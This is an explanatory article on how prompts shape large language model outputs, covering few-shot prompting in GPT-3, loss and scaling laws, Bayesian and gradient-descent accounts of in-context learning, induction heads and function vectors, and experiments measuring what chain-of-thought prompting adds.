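# Prompting large language models, its limits, and what scaling laws say about future capability

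## Prompts, training loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Users steer it with a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and documents. Developers plan training runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. People cite both prompt results and scaling laws as evidence of what these systems can do. One person might get a poor answer to a prompt and conclude that language models lack some ability, while another might extend a fitted curve to a hundred times more computing power and conclude that the ability is on its way. Either conclusion may be right, but neither follows directly from the evidence, and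 understanding why requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a prompt becomes a text

A chatbot writes all its text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its networks output 50,257 probabilities at each step. A sampling rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

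The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The prompt varies from one use to the next, but it must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once (2,048 for GPT-3).

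A model's output can also vary by chance. Brown and colleagues got four different poems from GPT-3 with one prompt for a poem in the style of Wallace Stevens, because their sampling rule picked at random from the more likely tokens. On multiple-choice tests, they usually compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options and counted the highest as its answer, without having it generate any text. A test score therefore depends on the weights, prompt, sampling rule and scoring method together, although people usually report it as a property of the model.

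### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a language model to do a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. They called it zero-shot prompting when the prompt held only an instruction, one-shot when it added one worked example, and few-shot when it held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Picking up a task from the prompt this way is called in-context learning.

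On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.4% right zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. An 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task got 37.4%. Testing GPT-3 only zero-shot would have underestimated its accuracy by a factor of almost three. The gain was much smaller on TriviaQA, another question set, where accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. If so, the zero-shot score was low partly because the format was unfamiliar.

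The mechanism is easier to see in LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank and gave several examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With one example, accuracy was lower than with no examples, at 72.5%. The few-shot prompt that helped the largest model reduced the accuracy of the smallest model in the same family from 42.7% to 22.0%, so no single prompt would have treated both models fairly.

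Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach the model a new task or only help it recognize one it saw in training. They thought the answer might differ by task, since translation must be learned in training, while unscrambling words may be learned from the examples. The distinction matters less for interpreting a test score, because in either case the same weights could produce 41.5%, and the zero-shot prompt did not elicit it.

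### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

The version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights as it processes an enormous body of text, making each actual next token more probable. A base model continues documents, so to get an answer from one, a user writes the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. For addition problems, Brown and colleagues wrote "Q" followed by the question, then "A" with nothing after it.

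Post-training is whatever training comes after that. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good responses, so that it can respond to a plain request. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. One use is to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean.

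One base model can yield several of these products. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI turned a single 32-billion-parameter base model into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the base model scored 43.8 and the latest Think version scored 96.2. The scores come from different evaluation suites, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training added. It is also hard to say how much of the gap is new ability, because Ettinger and colleagues designed the base model so that skills like reasoning would be "easily elicited during post-training", and mixed instructions and samples of written-out reasoning into the last stages of its training. A 2025 base model like this one is therefore closer to a post-trained model than GPT-3 was.

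Prompting advice has changed along with the models. In 2022, researchers found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved answers, and developers later trained models to reason this way without being asked. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI advised users of its early reasoning models to leave out "think step by step", start without examples, and add some only if needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a guide to a later model, recommends describing the desired outcome and the criteria for success, and specifying the process only when the exact steps matter.

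Chain-of-thought prompting still has some use, because reasoning is now often a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives "none" as that model's default reasoning effort and advises users who keep it there to encourage the model to think or outline its steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has no "none" setting, though the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna do. A finding about chain-of-thought prompts may therefore hold for a model at one setting but not at another. All of this is vendor advice, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of prompts.

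### Loss and perplexity

Test scores depend on prompts and formats. Pretraining has a simpler measure of success called the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a text begins "Last night" and continues "the dog barked", followed by a full stop, which leaves four tokens to predict. Say the model gives "the" a probability of 1/4, "dog" 1/8, "barked" 1/4 and the full stop 1/2 (invented figures). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. They add up to 5.55, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.39.

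Perplexity is the same quantity on a more intuitive scale. It is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this case it is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of text that researchers use to measure perplexity, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model without task-specific training.

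Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this. The loss depends on which text they choose and how the software splits it into tokens, so losses from two laboratories are rarely directly comparable. A prompt can change the loss on particular words, just as it can change a test score. GPT-3's perplexity on the missing word in LAMBADA fell from 3.00 to 1.92 with the few-shot prompt.

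### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters, N; the number of training tokens, D; and the training compute, C. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple rule ties the three together:

$$C = 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which was usually less than a tenth of the total for the models of that time.

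Brown and colleagues calculate GPT-3's training compute by multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The same rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, more than three times as much compute for a model less than a fifth of the size. Olmo 3 needed more compute because it trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 trained on fewer than two. Developers moved toward using more text per parameter after *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that the large models of the day had trained on too little text for their size.

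Running a trained model takes only the first two operations per parameter for each token. A short answer therefore takes little compute, but a reasoning model that writes ten thousand tokens before answering repeats those operations ten thousand times.

### What a power law looks like

When developers train a series of models with more and more compute and plot the losses, the points tend to follow a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form:

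$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Every time compute grows by the same factor, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion. Plotted with both axes on logarithmic scales, that part of the loss is a straight line, which makes it tempting to extrapolate.

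The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by 5%, provided there was enough data. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05. They didn't include a minimum loss in their fit, though they noted that the curve must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The table applies the compute exponent to a hypothetical model with a loss of 3.

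| Training compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 8.4 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.33, the next by 0.29 and the one after that by 0.26, with each step requiring ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The returns would be even smaller if some of the loss were irreducible. If that floor were 1.5 of the original 3, the first tenfold increase would remove only 0.16. The compute requirement rises steeply but regularly, and forecasters value that regularity. When Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more factors of ten with GPT-3, they saw only a slight departure from it. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating such a law as a universal theorem, since the slope can differ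 from one experimental regime to another. The table also does not show what a model with a loss of 2.38 can do that a model with a loss of 2.67 cannot.

### What a model did, what it could do, and what a larger one would do

GPT-3's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can mostly be answered from Wikipedia, show the effects of both prompting and scale. The 175-billion-parameter model got 14.6% right zero-shot, using one particular wording of the prompt. With 64 examples in the prompt it got 29.9%, so it could do at least that well with a better prompt. The 13-billion-parameter version, which took about a fourteenth of the training compute, got 7.8% zero-shot and 21.0% with examples. Someone who had only the smaller model in 2020 would have had to predict how much a larger one would improve on it, which turned out to be 7 to 9 points under the same kind of prompt.

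Prompting made more difference here than fourteen times the compute. The smaller model with examples beat the larger one without them, so comparing the two under these different prompts would have ranked them the wrong way round. This result comes from one benchmark and a model from 2020, and the effect may not be the same size in the models of 2026, but it is still possible to confuse gains from prompting with gains from compute.

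Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or light training. It is fairly safe to assume that an ability elicited by a prompt was already there, since prompting does not change the weights. With training, this depends on the amount, because enough training will create an ability as well as reveal one. The 2025 position paper *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, by Holtzman and Tan, argues that researchers first found nearly every major capability of language models through prompting, and that some would have stayed hidden otherwise. On that view, a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

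A successful prompt can also mislead. Holtzman and Tan recall that in 2023 and 2024, one group reported striking new abilities in an early version of GPT-4 and another found that some of them did not generalise. For instance, a model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one, and it did much better with shifts that are common on the internet. Those models are now old, but a narrow test can still make an ability look broader than it is. Test questions can also leak into the training data. Brown and colleagues found that in a quarter of their benchmarks, more than half the examples had possible overlap with the training data, although in most cases this hardly changed the scores.

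Most claims about the capability of language models therefore rest on one of two inferences. The first estimates present capability from a prompted score. The estimate is too low when the prompt was poor and too high when the test was narrow, leaked or unlike real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the last problem an "evaluation gap", because systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in practice.

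The other inference is from a fitted curve to future capability. It works only if the curve holds at levels of compute where nobody has yet measured it, and if lower loss leads to success at tasks people care about. The curve also covers only pretraining, whereas the same report says that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

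## How a prompt changes behaviour, from theory and from model internals

Examples in the prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's accuracy on WebQuestions. Theorists have two main explanations. In one, the examples are evidence about which task the user means. In the other, the network's attention layers carry out something close to a step of training on the examples. Other researchers have looked for the mechanism directly by removing parts of trained models or inserting signals into them. Both lines of work bear on the practical question of whether a model that fails under one prompt lacks the ability or needs a different prompt.

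### The prompt as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the way pretraining text hangs together. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so good predictions depend on recognising that the text is a biography. They call such a hidden theme a concept. A prompt full of examples is an odd sort of document, but the model can treat it in the same way, by averaging over the concepts it might have come from:

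$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concept}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

One of their prompts lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented figures, that the only possible concepts are nationality, with a starting probability of 0.2, and occupation, with 0.8, and that each example is ten times as likely under nationality. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of nationality by ten for each example, from 1:4 to 10:4 after the first and 100:4 after the second. Suppose also that the model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.6 in a nationality text and 0.02 in an occupation text.

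| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The model's knowledge about Curie stays at 0.6 in every row. The probability of the right answer quadruples only because the model's estimate of the task changes.

Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor becomes as accurate as possible given enough examples, but their proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each, and that the language model has learned the distribution of these documents perfectly. It also assumes that the prompt's concept appears in the training data, and that each example adds more information about that concept than the unnatural jumps between examples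 obscure.

They then trained small networks on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. It did not rise when the training data had only one concept, or when the prompts used concepts missing from the training data. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Loss predicted accuracy poorly. On one version of the data, a transformer with a loss of 1.33 reached 84.7% accuracy from prompts, while an LSTM (an older kind of network) with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 reached 95.8%.

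Real models fit this account fairly well in narrow tests. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) put sequences of biased coin flips in the prompt. The models often started with the wrong expectations, but they updated them roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the flips influenced them more than an explicit statement of the bias. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, up to 128 example answers written as a persona, then asked whether it would make various statements. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers shifted slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities in conditions left out of the fit, although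 the formula had to give later examples less weight than earlier ones.

A good fit of this kind does not show that a model is Bayesian, and *Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out that even a good average loss is not enough. A stricter test uses the martingale property. A Bayesian forecaster cannot expect its forecast to rise or fall on average, so its average forecast after the next observation must equal its current one. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this property on several toy tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general.

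The account still helps explain wrong answers. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error into the model's distance from the ideal predictor and uncertainty about the task. This uncertainty shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but no improvement in the model can remove it. A short prompt may therefore contain too little information for even a perfect model to determine what the user wants.

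### Attention as a step of learning

The rival account depends on how attention works. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, is a stack of layers that pass along a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can draw on. It then sums the value vectors, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

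von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this sum can equal a step of training. Suppose the prompt holds N pairs of inputs and outputs, and the task is to fit a linear rule to them. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from zero weights, one step with learning rate η gives this prediction for a new input x:

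$$\hat{y}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

An attention head computes the same thing if its keys are the example inputs, its values are the example outputs and its query is the new input. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, the correct answer for the rule "double it".

von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single attention layer on thousands of random problems of this type, and it ended up performing identically to one step of gradient descent. However, they had removed the softmax, the operation that makes a real head's attention weights positive and sum to one. Each of their tokens held an input together with its output, and the layer trained on nothing but regression. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023),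 in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two processes in LLaMa-7B, which had trained on ordinary text, and found that examples in the prompt and gradient steps on the same examples changed its outputs differently. They called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, kept the softmax and proved something more general. Take an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let *a* be the attention output without some part of the prompt, and δ the change in that output when the part is present. Removing the text and adding the following matrix to W leaves the result the same:

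$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying ΔW by *a* confirms this, because the product is Wδ, exactly what the missing text would have contributed. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it cannot by itself show that a model learns anything. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written as gradient descent on some loss. Their better evidence is that the implied changes closely tracked real fine-tuning on the same examples, though again only for regression. The matrix also depends on the current token, so in general no single edit to the weights can replace a prompt. Still, the result shows that a prompt can have the same effect as a restricted kind of weight change,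 so prompting need not be weak just because it leaves the weights alone.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism inside language models. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", a model can continue it by finding the earlier "Mrs" and repeating what followed. Two attention heads in different layers can do this together. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. The later one, called the induction head, uses that information to find tokens that came right after a previous "Mrs" and raises their probability.

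Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared during a short early period, and so did more than 75% of the models' eventual in-context learning. One-layer models showed neither change until the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could form induction heads. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. Copying can also make predictions worse, as when one model, during the same early period, got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

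Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and they removed no heads from their full-scale models. They did find heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched looser patterns, such as a month followed by a fruit. Later work has kept this account of the mechanism but made it more complicated. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, larger models use a more complex version of the same principle. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined, but removing the MLP in the same layer could hurt in-context copying at least as much as removing the head.

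### Function vectors and task vectors

Copying cannot explain how a model gives the opposite of a word that has not appeared before. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that represents the task itself. They gave a model prompts containing examples of a task, such as antonym pairs, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a rule, and replaced each head's output with its recorded average, one head at a time. A few heads did the most to restore the right answer. They added up the average outputs of these heads and called the sum a function vector.

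Inserting this vector into a model's middle layers helped it answer queries that came with no examples. Across six simple tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These scores cover only queries that the model already answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how often the vector could trigger an ability the model already had.

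Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They copied a model's whole internal state at the arrow in a prompt like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and inserted it while the model processed "Corn →" alone. This preserved 80 to 90% of the accuracy achieved with examples, whereas with no examples and no insertion the models managed only 10 to 20%. When the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted state came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. All the tasks were simple and had one-token answers.

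In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two competing explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many prompts. Disabling the heads that carry function vectors sharply reduced few-shot accuracy, and these heads mattered more relative to induction heads in larger models. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact.

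Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues came from how they measured in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Predicting later text better and picking up a task from examples therefore depend on partly different mechanisms, and a result about one may not apply to the other. The two kinds of head are related, though, as many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

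Recent work has complicated this account. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) again found that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, but that the loss from disabling induction heads grows with a token's position in the text. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found in three small models that some function-vector heads support the right answer and others suppress it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models form the transferable part of their record of the task only when it is needed, rather than steadily refining one record as examples accumulate.

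### Different wordings, different machinery

Written instructions and examples of the same task can produce partly different signals inside a language model, so the wording of a test may matter. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both. Of the 20 most important attention heads for each, the two shared only seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion ones. Inserting both vectors usually worked better than inserting either alone, though for some models doubling one vector worked about as well.

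The format of a prompt matters even when the prompt contains only examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters to extract function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated across the two formats. In one case, where the target was an English antonym for "salty", the vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points, while the vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

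Todd and colleagues called function vectors robust, but most of the variations they tested were milder, such as changes to the punctuation between examples. Even with these variations, average accuracy on bare queries in GPT-J was 40.0%, compared with 57.5% for the original format.

Opiełka and colleagues found other heads that encode the relation in much the same way whatever the format, but these had little causal effect on the models' answers. A vector built from these heads using multiple-choice prompts still raised "sweet" by 35 points. So a model can contain usable information about a task but not use it when the prompt is in a particular format. This is a plausible mechanism for sensitivity to wording.

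### Why writing out the steps adds computing power

Other failures happen because the model has to answer too soon. A transformer processes all the tokens within a layer in parallel, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so it goes through 80 rounds of computation to produce each token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a thousand.

The obvious way to track five cups through a long list of swaps takes one step per swap, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. Combining swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, takes fewer rounds if each round is done in parallel, but the number of rounds still grows with the list. A model that must give the final order immediately has only a fixed number of rounds. If it writes down the order after every swap, it gets another full pass through the network for each token it writes.

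William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth, provided that the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot solve the cup problem for arbitrarily long lists. Their later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows how much written steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, including the cup problem. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The last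 two results assume a slightly modified architecture.

Guhao Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). If the same kind of conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth that answers arithmetic problems directly must grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the derivation. The small transformers they trained struggled to answer directly but learned to produce correct solutions step by step.

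These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, so they don't guarantee that a model will write correct steps when a user asks for them. Experiments are needed to measure the gain in practice. But the theorems do mean that a test that allows only an immediate answer measures only part of what the model can compute when it writes out steps first.

### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

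In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi investigated the limits of prompting by studying prefixes, which are trained vectors placed before the input. A prefix is more flexible than a written prompt because its vectors need not correspond to any token. Anything a prefix cannot do, a written prompt therefore cannot do either.

Their main result follows from the way a head divides its attention. Suppose a head gives three input tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half the attention, the weights fall to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 but stay in the proportion 6:3:1. A prefix can draw attention away from the input and add something of its own to the output, but it cannot make that head give the third token more weight than the first. In a deeper network it can do more, because it changes the vectors that later layers receive.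 Even so, when Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, no prefix they trained could make it sort in descending order. Ordinary fine-tuning could. A prefix could also select among several tasks that a model had already learned.

Later results seem to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) proves that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu et al., 2024) proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

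Both sets of results can be true because they concern different weights. In the 2024 construction by Petrov and colleagues, a very long prefix takes nearly all the attention and acts as a lookup table, so the proportions among the input tokens no longer matter. This requires a head with suitable weights and a table that grows as the approximation becomes finer. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer as an interpreter that runs the prompt as a program by writing out intermediate steps. Neither proof shows that pretraining produces such weights, or that anyone could find the necessary prompt. The sorting experiment shows that training can also produce weights that no prefix of the kind tested will redirect. A recent language model that can follow written instructions step by step is probably closer to the interpreter than to the sorting model, but experiments are needed to establish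 how close.

### From proofs and small models to frontier models

The theorems that limit immediate answers apply as inputs grow without bound, so they don't give a length at which a particular model must fail. A model with a hundred layers might handle 50 swaps in one pass and fail at 500, or it might fail at 20 because training never produced a good method. The proofs that a model can do a task show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent on ordinary text would find them.

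Experiments on model internals avoid these problems but cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Yin and Steinhardt tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, and the balance between the two kinds of head shifted a great deal between their smallest and largest models, so applying their results to models many times larger would be a guess. Opiełka and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but on simple tasks such as pluralising a noun. Outside researchers cannot repeat either experiment on the leading closed models because they don't have access to the weights.

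Post-training further widens the gap between theory and the models in use, because most of the theory concerns pretrained networks. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from instructions worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the limit on what they can compute in a single pass does not apply to a whole response. It is harder to know whether such a long chain of steps stays correct, and theorems about expressive power do not establish this.

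## Experiments on how much a better prompt adds

Researchers usually measure what a prompt adds by running one model on the same questions with two prompts and taking the difference in scores. The result depends as much on the weaker prompt, the baseline, as on the better one. In 2022, adding examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt more than doubled a large model's accuracy on mathematics problems. By 2026, asking for reasoning added a few points to some models' scores and nothing to others', largely because many models now write out their reasoning by default.

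### The first chain-of-thought results

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested two prompts with several models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. The baseline prompt contained solved problems with only the answers, while the other contained eight solved problems with the reasoning written out before each answer. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, the second prompt more than doubled accuracy and beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had a second model checking its solutions. Accuracy rose little or fell on problems that needed only one step. The same was true for small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

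Wei and colleagues also tested why including reasoning in the examples worked. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, and also when they put the reasoning after the answer. The model therefore seemed to need the content of the steps before it answered. This fits the theory that written steps help by letting a model build on its own intermediate results. But the dots may have failed only because PaLM had never learned to use them. Holtzman and Tan cite a 2024 study in which models did benefit from extra tokens without writing out their reasoning.

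Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples, added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and reported similar improvements. However, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) compared prompts with and without chain of thought and found no significant gain. With all its models combined, the largest difference was 2.78 points on a set of arithmetic questions, and this could easily have been chance (p = 0.18). Accuracy hardly changed even where the prompt turned short answers into long ones.

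### Step-by-step prompts on current models

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting methods on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Eight models without built-in reasoning averaged 48.3% accuracy with a direct prompt. Five ways of asking for reasoning raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences among the five were small enough to be due to chance. On four open reasoning models, asking for reasoning changed accuracy by at most about half a point. Switching on built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, but by only 2.1 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

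The contrast between base models and post-trained ones is larger in mathematics. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the effect of a cue, a short piece of text placed just before the model's answer. The cue added 16 to 43 points to four base models from the Olmo and Qwen3 families, even though their prompt already contained four worked examples. It added 1.6 points to Olmo's Instruct version, 6 or 7 to two post-trained Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, and almost nothing with thinking on. However, one 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was still sensitive to the prompt after reinforcement learning. It gained nothing from the cue under the prompt it had trained with, but 38 points under a different one.

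*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, found that small changes in the prompt or the scoring could greatly change a single model's results. Another Wharton study tested the common advice to tell a model that it is an expert. According to Knowledge at Wharton, these personas did not consistently improve six models' accuracy on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and sometimes reduced it.

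The Wharton group also found that chain-of-thought prompts help most with models that do not reason unprompted, often older or smaller ones. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that this finding depends on what counts as a direct answer. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answers.

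To see how much this matters, they asked 29 open models for only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the answers still ran past 16 tokens, and most of these long answers contained a step of reasoning. They then forced a direct answer by writing the opening words of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after at most 16 more tokens. The choice of baseline mattered even for the most accurate model they tested, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, it scored 2.7 points higher with chain of thought than when asked for only the answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly.

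The 2.7 figure is roughly what a user can expect from adding "think step by step" to an ordinary request. The 16.0 figure is closer to the value of the written steps, though starting a model's reply and cutting it short can also disturb the answer in other ways. The baseline prompt in *ReasonLab* asked for only the answer letter but left room for thousands of tokens, so its gain of about four points may also understate the value of written reasoning.

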